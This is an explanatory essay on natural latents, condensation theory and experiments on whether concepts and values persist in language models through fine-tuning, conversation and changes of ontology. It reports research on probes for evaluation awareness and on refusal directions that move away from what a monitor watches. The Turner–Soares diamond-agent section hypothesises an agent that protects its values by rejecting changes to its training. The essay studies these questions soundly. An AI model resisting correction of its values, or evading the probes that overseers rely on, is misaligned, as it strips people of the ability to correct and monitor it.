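Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either of the two observations alone, and the observations are independent given that quantity. For example, if two random 20-bit strings always share their first ten bits and are otherwise independent, those ten bits are the natural latent.

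A little noise is enough to break it. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) relates the two conditions to older measures of common information, one due to Gács and Körner and the other to Wyner, and notes that a typical pair of variables has no exact natural latent. How close can an approximate one come? *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) answers this for two people who watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners, where the two feeds follow bell curves with correlation $\rho$. If a concept has to explain all the agreement between the feeds, the amount of it that each viewer could learn only from the other's feed is at least

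$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+\rho)\ \text{bits}$$

when the two viewers are missing equal amounts. Allowing the concept to leave some agreement unexplained reduces this. The last column of the table gives the best compromise, in which the larger of the two kinds of error is as small as possible.

| Correlation between the feeds | Information they share | Missing from each feed if the concept explains everything | Best compromise |
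|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.20 bits | 0.46 bits | 0.18 bits |
| 0.99 | 2.83 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 1 | unlimited | 0 | 0 |

The missing amount grows as the feeds become more alike, and falls to zero only when they are identical. To see why, suppose Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times. The die's bias explains everything their results have in common. Seeing Bob's rolls as well would double Alice's data and halve the variance of her estimate of the bias. This would give her half a bit more information about the bias, however many rolls she had already made.

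Half a bit makes little difference to a quantity like temperature, which a large chunk of gas determines to 20 bits or more. It would matter far more for a yes-or-no concept, which contains at most one bit. Someone with half a bit of uncertainty about such a question can guess correctly at most about 89% of the time.

### A failed proof and its replacement

The camera calculation uses a weaker kind of redundancy, which defines stochastic natural latents. It requires only that, given one observation, the other adds almost nothing about $\Lambda$. A variable that recorded the temperature together with an unrelated coin toss would pass, because neither chunk of gas gives any information about the toss. It would fail the stricter, deterministic version, which requires each chunk to determine the whole variable. The strict version has the advantage of uniqueness. *Approximately Deterministic Natural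 Latents* gives the example of a die's bias, which a thousand rolls determine to reasonable precision.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with errors at most a constant factor larger. They offered a bounty for a proof, then published their own, with a factor of 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a step in it that could multiply the errors without limit, and Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the proof. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood report that they could not prove the conjecture either, but that the largest factor they found numerically was about 1.82. The flaw does not affect the translation theorem, which uses the strict definition throughout.

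The conjecture is now a theorem. Lorell (2026), in *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, gives a proof in the proof-checking language Lean, which he produced over about a month with the help of AI models. For any two finite observations, it establishes that

$$\text{smallest total deterministic error}\le C\times\text{total stochastic error}$$

with $C=1771$. Later versions reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, and a reader found that it must be at least 1.948. A separate Lean proof extends the result to any number of observations. With $C=96$, a stochastic natural latent whose errors total 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic one whose errors total at most 0.096.

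So far the proof has done more to confirm the result than to explain it. Lorell calls it "not suitable for even impolite human company" and hopes a simpler proof will explain why the problem was so hard.

The theorem has to add the errors together, because a version in which mediation stayed exactly as good would be false. Suppose $X$ is a fair coin toss and $Y$ is a copy of it that is sometimes wrong. A stochastic variable can equal $X$ one time in a hundred and otherwise be blank. It then explains 1% of the agreement between $X$ and $Y$, with 1% of the redundancy error it would have if it always equaled $X$. A deterministic rule can't explain just 1%, so it either explains none of the agreement or has a redundancy error 100 times as large.

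### Condensation: dividing a description into concepts

A natural latent is a single variable, but a model of the world contains many concepts, some more general than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with whole systems of concepts. Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using an imaginary information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

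The notebooks are latent variables, and the answers are the "given" variables. Write $\Lambda_T$ for the notebook whose tags are the set $T$. The cost of answering a set of questions $S$ is

$$\text{cost}(S)=\sum_{T\cap S\ne\varnothing}H\big(\Lambda_T\mid\text{notebooks with all of } T\text{'s tags and more}\big)\ \ge\ H(X_S)$$

A clerk who needs a specialised notebook always fetches the more general ones too, so the specialised notebook does not have to repeat their contents. The combined length of the notebooks fetched for a set of questions $S$ is at least $H(X_S)$, the information in the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions.

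*Elementary Condensation* (2026) works through a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two options from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic carries one bit and each word choice adds another, for a total of four. The table compares three ways of storing these bits.

| Questions asked | Minimum | Each word stored whole | Topic tagged 1, 2 and 3 | Topic tagged only 2 and 3 |
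|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 bits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Storing each word whole repeats the topic three times. In the last column, word 1 needs its own copy of the topic, so the topic is counted twice in any question about word 1 and another word. Only the arrangement that keeps the topic in a notebook shared by all three words reaches the minimum for every question.

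According to Eisenstat's objectivity theorem, two people who perfectly condense the same given variables must have corresponding concepts. For any set of tags, one person's notebooks that have all those tags, and possibly others, contain the same information as the other person's. Anyone who stored the three words perfectly would therefore have a notebook for the topic, whatever they called it. Nearly perfect condensations correspond approximately, though information may end up in neighbouring notebooks.

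Perfect condensation is sometimes impossible. For example, two fair coins are tossed, and a third variable records whether they match. Each variable contains one bit, and any two determine the third, so each pair contains two bits, as do all three together. For the number of bits read to reach all these minimums, the notebook with all three tags would have to contain minus one bit. Demski notes that sometimes even an approximately perfect condensation does not exist.

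An exact natural latent always gives a perfect condensation. The latent goes in a notebook with every tag, and whatever remains of each variable goes in a notebook of its own. Condensation can also represent concepts that concern only some of the variables, such as a topic shared by two words out of three. As Demski describes in *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), both theories start from the assumption that two agents share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and reach the conclusion that the agents will share many abstract concepts too. Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and would prefer a theory of what agents have in common, without a universally correct way to represent the world. Demski observes, though, that Eisenstat's own mathematics also identifies a correct set of concepts whenever its conditions hold.

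### What the 2026 work on condensation found

Eisenstat's theory defines a good division but gives no method for finding one. *Elementary Condensation* used the score to compare existing methods of extracting features from language models. One was a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's internal state by a few active features chosen from a long list. Another was principal component analysis, an older statistical method that finds the directions in which the data vary most. On artificial data with seven known shared facts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score, well ahead of the other methods. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories.

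The autoencoder did worse than principal component analysis when the shared fact was which of 50 words had appeared at the start of a list. Each method could use only four yes-or-no features. The autoencoder used them for individual words, and a feature that is active 2% of the time carries at most 0.14 bits. Principal component analysis produced vaguer features that were active about 20% of the time, which can carry up to 0.72 bits each. So the score depends on how well a method's assumptions fit the data. The experiments did not test the claim that matters for translating between models, which is that two good condensations agree.

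A version of the theory that uses strings of text instead of probabilities has a technical flaw. Suppose 70% of the digits in a long random binary string are 1s. Each digit contains 0.88 bits of information on average, but nobody can write a single digit in less than one bit, so a notebook recording the 70% would save no space. Encoding the digits in groups makes the notebook useful, but then answering a question about one digit requires fetching the whole group. Demski proposes symbols that count as different numbers of bits. *A Way to Think About Condensation in the Algorithmic Setting* suggests that the most general notebook should supply probabilities for the contents of the others, which would then determine how many bits those contents count as.

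Demski also has doubts about condensation as a model of thought. It accounts for the effort of fetching information but not the effort of reasoning with it, and its results depend on the artificial rule that clerks must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag.

### Who decides what to compare

All these theorems assume that someone has already divided the world into observations, and physics alone does not determine that division. Estimating a gas's temperature from a single molecule gives a typical error of about 80%, while a trillion molecules give the temperature to within one part in a million. Temperature is therefore a natural latent when each observation is a large chunk of gas, but not when each is a single molecule.

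Natural latents also depend on the time scale. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if part of a system's state lasts for a certain time while everything else gets scrambled, the lasting part is a natural latent between the beginning and the end. When a hot block of iron is put into a sealed, insulated tank of cold water, the iron and the water each keep their own temperature over one second. Over a day they reach the same temperature, and only the total energy lasts. Both descriptions are objectively correct, but which one to use depends on a person's purposes. Someone deciding whether to touch the iron needs the two temperatures.

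What *Elementary Condensation* found also depended on how the data was divided. In random passages from the web, it found almost nothing shared between positions such as the third word and the seventh. Dividing the text by grammar instead of by position might have revealed some concepts, so this result isn't evidence that web pages contain none. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on a division. An AI and a person with the same purposes probably could, but an AI that is still learning what people care about may not know which divisions matter to them.

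*A Test Suite for Concepts* says that work on natural latents keeps returning to the same few examples, such as gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and rarely discusses "friendship", "loyalty" or "goodness". Debates about human values are mostly about concepts of the latter kind. The post proposes examples for testing each new piece of mathematics, ranging from balls and oranges, through a particular dog named Fido, to monogamy and consciousness. It includes only nouns and doesn't work through any of the examples. It also reports two opposite worries about the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky fears that an AI might share none of the concepts people use to reflect on their own minds and values, and Charlie Steiner fears that there will be too many candidate concepts for human values.

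Readers of the post suggested harder cases. Chairs differ widely in shape and material, and what they share is that one person can sit on them, so "chair" depends on human bodies and habits in a way that "ideal gas" does not. Honesty may apply only between agents that communicate as rough equals. People who set poisoned traps for ants deceive the ants, but hardly anyone would call them dishonest, and it's unclear why a much more capable AI would regard deceiving people differently. Even animals in the same surroundings may classify objects differently. One reader mentioned studies in which people grouped objects mainly by shape and dogs relied more on size and texture. These examples weaken the argument that the concepts people value meet the theorems' conditions, though they don't contradict the theorems.

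### Whether "person" and "wellbeing" would qualify

Suppose the AI in the person example can see someone in a chair through a camera and hear them through a microphone. Either sensor would usually be enough for the AI to tell that a person is there, so "a person is present" is redundant across the two. The concept only needs this redundancy to carry over to the atomic model. It isn't a natural latent, because the picture and the sound also share other information, such as the person's age and mood. If the atomic model makes about the same predictions as the old model about what the two sensors will record, and fully explains why the picture and the sound are correlated, its variables determine whether a person is present.

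The guarantee can preserve the wrong concept. To find the old concept in the new model, the AI would take each state of the new variables and apply its old rule to the picture that state would produce. This amounts to atucker's proposal to reuse the old labels, with a proof that the labels will be consistent. If the AI had compared only two camera angles, "human shape" would have been redundant across them, and the AI would have carried over a concept that includes statues. The microphone excludes silent statues, but the concept could still include a talking robot.

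Rare cases get almost no protection, because the error is an average over everything the model expects to happen. If one observation in 10,000 is of a patient in an irreversible coma, misclassifying every such patient would add less than 0.0015 bits to the error. The AI's own plans could also make a rare mistake common, as in the example of the ten statues.

"Person" can also name a general category, like "dog". *Natural Latents: The Concepts* considers two random groups of at least 1,000 dogs. Either group is enough to estimate what dogs are generally like, and the groups are roughly independent given those general facts, so the general facts are a natural latent. The same should hold for people, but someone has to decide first who belongs in the groups. Including embryos would yield a different natural latent from excluding them. An AI could find both in its atomic model and still not know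 which one its designers meant.

The agent that counted saved souls would learn only that its evidence carries over to a new model. A parish register and a photograph of the ceremony each show whether someone has been baptised, so "baptised" is redundant and any adequate new model will determine it.

"Wellbeing" is less likely than "person" to be a concept that different models are guaranteed to share. Someone's expression, medical record and own account of their life are all evidence of how they are doing, but none is conclusive. If two such measures behaved like the camera feeds, with a correlation of 0.5, they would share only 0.21 bits, and a concept that explained all of it would leave each measure at least 0.29 bits short on average. The word also contains a judgement. One reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* lists "flourishing" among the concepts whose definitions include the idea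 that the thing is good, so people who agree about every fact of someone's life may still disagree about whether that person is flourishing.

An AI might do better to look for a pattern in people's judgements about wellbeing. It could collect what people say about the wellbeing of thousands of others and divide the answers into two large random samples. Whatever both samples showed about how people use the word could be a natural latent. From it, the AI would learn what people generally call wellbeing and where they disagree, but not how to resolve the disagreements.

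## What happens to learned concepts and goals in trained networks

The theorems on natural latents and condensation give conditions under which a better model must contain an old concept, but they don't show whether the networks people train meet those conditions. Researchers can check this directly by taking a network that has learned a concept, training it further on something else, and seeing what has happened to the concept and to the behaviour that used it.

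### How a network stores a concept

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B is a language model with eight billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each of its lists has 4,096 entries, so a text corresponds to a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. For example, true statements tend to lie further along a certain direction than false ones.

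The standard recipe for finding such a direction, which *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) sets out, is to average the activations $h$ over examples that have a feature, do the same for examples that lack it, and subtract:

$$v=\bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model runs pushes its output towards the concept without changing any weights. When used this way, $v$ is called a steering vector. A probe reads the activations without changing them. A typical probe computes a score $w\cdot h+b$ from the activations $h$, where $w$ and $b$ are fixed, and a positive score means the concept is present.

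Further training can change the direction a network uses to represent a concept, because the training error doesn't depend on which direction it uses. If one layer starts to write "person" in a new direction and the later layers learn to read it there, the network's output stays the same, but a probe trained before the change still reads the old direction.

Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, which average (2, 0) for pictures with a person and (0, 0) for pictures without one. The probe computes its score by subtracting 1 from the first number. Further training then rotates the direction for "person".

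| Rotation | Average with a person | Old probe's score with a person | Old probe's score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| 30° | (1.73, 1) | 0.73 | −1 |
| 90° | (0, 2) | −1 | −1 |

After a 90° rotation, the old probe is useless, although a new probe that read the second number would work perfectly. Neither probe tests whether the agent's behaviour depends on the number the probe reads. If the layers that choose the action respond only to a third number, such as one that records whether the scene is a kitchen, both probes could work while the agent ignores people.

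Fitting a new probe tests whether the concept persists, and applying the old probe unchanged tests whether that probe still finds it. Testing whether behaviour depends on the concept requires changing the activations along the concept's direction and checking whether the network's choices change.

### Probes and steering vectors after fine-tuning

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes on four base models to detect harmful requests. Base models have learned only to predict text. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The harmless and harmful prompts used the same alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person.

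The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by only 17° to 35°, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always 87° to 93° apart. The change in the probes' AUROC, the chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

Simple geometry explains most of this. If the two kinds of prompt form round clouds of equal size and the direction between them turns by an angle $\theta$, an old probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of their separation. For the reasoning models, this predicts 82% to 86%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.89. The probes kept 88% to 98%, which suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their output. Directions for unrelated features, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

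The concept that survived may partly have been "sounds dangerous" rather than harmfulness. On prompts from another source, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Tsatsos did not measure the models' behaviour, so the experiment shows only that the old probes still work.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) also tested steering in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. In Llama-3.1-8B, a truth probe from the base model classified statements in the chat model about as accurately as the chat model's own probe did, with a difference of less than four percentage points on each of six subjects. Adding the base model's truth direction also switched the chat model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as adding its own. The base model's truth probe therefore still works in the chat model, and at least one kind of behaviour still depends on the base model's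 truth direction.

The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues looked in the base model, an intermediate model and the finished chat model for a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. They then removed each direction from the chat model's activations on harmful requests, or added it on harmless ones.

| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
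|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |
| Intermediate model | 36% | 98% |
| Finished chat model | 1% | 100% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the chat model. Base models do refuse some harmful requests, so post-training (the stages that turn a base model into an assistant) did not create refusal from nothing, but it moved control of refusal away from that direction. Someone monitoring the direction would have lost track of the behaviour. This matters for stored values because a rule about what to refuse is closer to a value than a representation of which statements are true is.

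Du and colleagues also copied activations between models. The base model's representations of facts nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the post-trained model's representations often failed in the base model, so post-training had kept the old representations and added new ones.

Other experiments also show that the largest change comes between the base model and the first stage of post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes to detect whether a model is taking a test. The probe directions from three post-trained versions of Olmo were within about 4° of one another, but the base model's was 34° or 44° away, depending on the model's size.

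How much else changes depends on the training. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that training a language model on mathematical reasoning mainly changed a small subset of its features. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning of a model that links images with text changed the basis of the representation as well as the strength of individual features. Penalizing departures from the original activations limited the drift, though features could still change.

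### Truth that changes during a conversation

A model's representation of a concept can also change while its weights stay fixed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers, and fitted a probe to separate factual answers from false ones. When they then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers, the probe's scores reversed. The scores of a second probe, for ethical answers, also reversed.

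As in Jayabahu's experiment with allies and rivals, the probes may have detected the answer the situation called for. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the truth probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it gave correct scores in both settings. They did not run this check on ethics, so their ethics result is weaker evidence that a representation of ethics itself reversed.

The improved truth probe then failed in ordinary conversation. The researchers replayed two dialogues, one in which the model comes to describe the powers of chakras and calls itself a god, and another about whether it is conscious. The probe's scores for general science questions hardly moved, but its scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed, and the model's own answers got much worse.

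| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% (both conversations) |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |

Lampinen and colleagues think this is role play and that the model keeps its knowledge. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the scores shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. Asking the model for a science-fiction story had much less effect. The changes were smaller in smaller models, and very small in one with four billion weights. In some tests, steering along the same direction had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

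The wording of a prompt also affects probe accuracy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that probes fitted to arithmetic were more accurate on factual questions when the prompt asked the model to judge whether a statement was correct.

If an agent values people, checking its concepts at the start of a task would therefore not cover the rest of the task. The conversation about consciousness is especially relevant because whether a program has a mind is one of the borderline cases in the person example. If a model's answer to that question depends on the role it is playing, it has no stable answer on which to base a value.

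### Different models and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

An agent might replace its network instead of training it further. Its old probes and steering vectors would then need translating, because the new network's activations may not even have the same number of dimensions.

A concept found in one model can sometimes be translated into another. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a linear map between the spaces in which two models represent words, and used it to transfer steering vectors from one model to the other. Subtracting a transferred vector could make the second model's text less toxic. The method worked within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, and it requires the two spaces to have similar shapes. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) learned a map from a smaller Gemma model's activations to a larger one's, and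 used it to steer the larger model with vectors from the smaller. In both cases, someone first had to find the concept in the original model.

There might be a general reason for such maps to exist. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues tested this by measuring whether different models place the same items close together. If the hypothesis is true, an agent's successive models should also become more alike, and its old concepts should be easier to find in the new ones.

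*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two flaws in the usual measurements of similarity between models' representations. Some scores rise with the number of dimensions even when two representations have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a good match by luck.

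Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption went with which picture, so that any remaining similarity was due to chance. If $\tau$ is the score that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a chance level of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 captioned images. One kind of score compares the whole pattern of similarities between items. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another kind counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models share, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, they agreed more with vision models about which items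 were neighbours, but not about how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim, about neighbours only, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Global convergence remains an open question, because Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting a maximum over layers can remove the global trend. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says the evidence that representations converge is overwhelming, but that there is no consensus on what they converge to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of score differ in both scale and what they compare, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

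Some of the similarity may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Chance similarity of the kind Gröger and colleagues describe might explain part of this, but the comparison shows that models can have a high raw score without sharing a picture of reality. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that related concepts clustered together in three of four models, but synonyms with very different wording clustered in only one. The clusters seem to reflect which words occur together more than what the words mean.

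Even if two models agreed fully on which things are neighbours, much about values would remain undecided. Both could place a statue near living people, but only one might count it as a person. Agreement about neighbours would help an agent find the right region of its new model, but the agent would still have to decide which things in that region are people.

### Values under further training

A network can keep a concept while the choices that depend on it change, so its behaviour has to be tested separately. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that Llama and Qwen models expressed during post-training. The first stage, training to imitate example answers, generally established these values, and later training on people's preferences rarely changed them.

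Values learned earlier in training may be more deeply ingrained. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, to about 10% of a model's training documents. Some models were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining (the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text), and others only near the end. All had the same post-training.

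The models that read the reflections from the start followed the constitution more closely and chose better in moral dilemmas outside their training, such as whether to report fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. Models that read them later chose no better in the dilemmas than ordinary models. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a small model to 19 in a larger one trained on five times as much text. But reading the reflections later worked at least as well for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

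The benefit also depended on post-training that connected the assistant with the voice of the reflections. When the post-training examples had a different character, much of the benefit disappeared, even though the model had read the same reflections. A model can presumably learn what a person with good values would say without acting like that person.

The content of later training also matters. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose pretraining had made them better aligned generally stayed so through further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) trained models to have compassion for animals at an intermediate stage of training, and found that later training on code preserved this compassion while training on helpfulness weakened it. The result held for two datasets and two training methods. Perhaps training on helpfulness alters the parts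 of the network that compassion depends on.

Unlike learned goals, goals given only in a prompt are not trained into the weights. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that were told to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then to maximise profit. Most of the models drifted from their current goal, often in both phases.

### Training an agent to value diamonds

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that fairly ordinary training could produce an agent that values diamonds and keeps valuing them as its concepts improve. His aim is more modest than Yudkowsky's, since the agent has to make a lot of diamonds but doesn't have to maximise them and may want other things too.

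The agent starts as a network that has learned to predict a lot of data, so it already has a concept of diamond. It learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom are fetching diamonds. The trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, some chairs or a white shiny object that isn't a diamond. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Turner expects the easiest change to be a link from the existing concept to an action, so that the agent approaches a diamond when one is nearby. He calls such a link a shard, meaning an influence on decisions that activates in certain situations.

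The tasks get harder, from walking across a room to winning at chess and solving mazes, but there is always a diamond at the end. The agent's picture of the world improves throughout. Because the old concept of diamond keeps leading to rewards, training keeps strengthening it, and a new concept has little chance to replace it. Eventually the agent understands its own training well enough to protect its values, and it rejects any change it expects to result in fewer diamonds. Nobody has to define a diamond exactly, since the agent aims for typical examples.

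In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares replied that tasks hard enough to make the agent intelligent would also reward other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He also argued that whatever it learned about diamonds could easily turn into an interest in glittering things, stones with a certain cut, or being near diamonds.

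Soares also expected these values to change once the agent reflected on them. People care more reliably about those in front of them than about distant strangers. Someone who notices this might decide to care more about strangers, or decide that the concern for people nearby was never important, and the strength of the original feeling doesn't determine which they choose. An agent with many shards would face many such conflicts, and Soares saw no argument that it would resolve them in favour of diamonds.

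Turner answered that the agent might value glittering things as well as diamonds, but that this would not ruin the plan. If diamonds strongly influence its decisions when it settles conflicts between its values, it will reject any settlement that leads to no diamonds. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly, but thought simple changes to the training could plausibly prevent this.

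One commenter asked whether people would stop having children as they became more intelligent, since evolution gave them many separate urges instead of one goal of reproducing. Another replied that richer and better-educated populations do have fewer children, partly because contraception separates sex from reproduction. Even a birth rate only slightly below replacement leads to no descendants over enough generations. The reply describes the kind of change Soares feared, in which new options separate things that used to go together.

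The experiments support parts of both positions. Truth directions that still work after post-training make it more plausible that a concept learned early can survive a lot of further learning. The early reflections in Minder and colleagues' models support Turner's emphasis on forming values early. The compassion results fit his idea of putting a diamond at the end of every task. A value seems to fade when later training rewards something that competes with it.

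But the refusal results give some reason to doubt Turner's account, since post-training changed what controlled the behaviour even though refusal already existed in the base model. The evidence favours Soares on wrong targets. The CoinRun agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin, and the probes for harmful requests also responded to requests that only sounded harmful. Turner's sapphires and shiny objects would help in the same way moving the coins did, but only against confusions the trainers had thought of. *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* objects more generally that such plans contain steps nobody knows how to carry out.

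There is little evidence about reflection. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a conversation about a model's own nature can reverse what it represents as true, but the change was temporary, and the model seems to have been playing a role. One commenter suggested also training the agent while it reflects, by rewarding it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. The trainers would then have to tell whether the agent had reached that conclusion or had only learned to report it.

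Turner himself listed a change of ontology among the open questions. Suppose an agent values being near diamonds and thinks it is a robot, but then discovers that it is a program running on many computers in a distant building. It isn't obvious what "near" would then mean to it.

### A direct test of values after a change of ontology

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a model's values survive a new theory of what the valued things are. Northen and Wang (2026) may come closest in *Teach reality, not ethics*. They trained language models on documents, based on research papers, about how people, living systems and AI depend on one another. The documents left out anything about what an AI does for people or nature. The models then had to choose between harmful and harmless sources of things such as timber and food, under pressure that rose to threats to shut them down.

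Before the training, Llama-3.3-70B made 70 harmful choices out of 300, all of them under the two highest levels of pressure. Afterwards it made none. A control set of documents in the same style, with the ecology removed, produced no improvement in a smaller model. When the trained Llama had to pick from a fixed list of options, however, it still chose badly in about 64% of cases at the two highest levels of pressure. Northen and Wang trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

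Even a large and reliable effect would not show that the models' values had changed, because an agent with fixed values should also choose differently when it learns that destroying a forest harms people. The documents also argued that living systems are useful to AI, so a model might protect them for its own benefit.

A direct test would have to hold the consequences fixed and change only the description of what the world contains. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a useful tool for this, fine-tuning on synthetic documents. It found that repeating a fact directly and keeping it consistent with its fictional setting matter more than making the documents look realistic.

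Researchers could invent creatures called velks, which documents describe as living lights with no parts, and train a model to protect them. A second set of documents would then report that each velk is a swarm of tiny motes moving in a certain pattern, without mentioning velks' worth. The model would face choices that describe only the motes. Let $r_{\text{before}}$ be how often it protected velks before the discovery, $r_{\text{after}}$ how often it protects the right swarms afterwards, and $r_0$ how often a model that knows the new theory but never learned to value velks does so. The share of the value that survives is

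$$\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_0}{r_{\text{before}}-r_0}$$

With rates of 90%, 60% and 30%, half of it survives.

The researchers would also have to test whether the model can identify which swarms are velks. If it can't, it hasn't learned the theory, and its choices aren't evidence about its values. A second model should be trained on equally long documents about unrelated discoveries to measure ordinary forgetting. Applying an old probe for velks and fitting a new one would show whether the concept had moved or disappeared. Removing the concept's direction from the activations would show whether the model's choices still depended on it.

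Other versions could cover the harder parts of the person example. In one, the new theory could include swarms with half the pattern, for which the training gave no right answer, and the researchers could record whether the model asks about them or decides on its own whether they count as velks. In another, velks could turn out to be an optical illusion, and the researchers could record whether the model drops its goal, protects whatever caused the illusion, or goes on as before.

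A model could also pass because it has read a lot of human writing, in which people still love their friends after learning about atoms. That would be encouraging for models that learn from human text, but would provide little evidence about an agent that learned its values and its physics in some other way.
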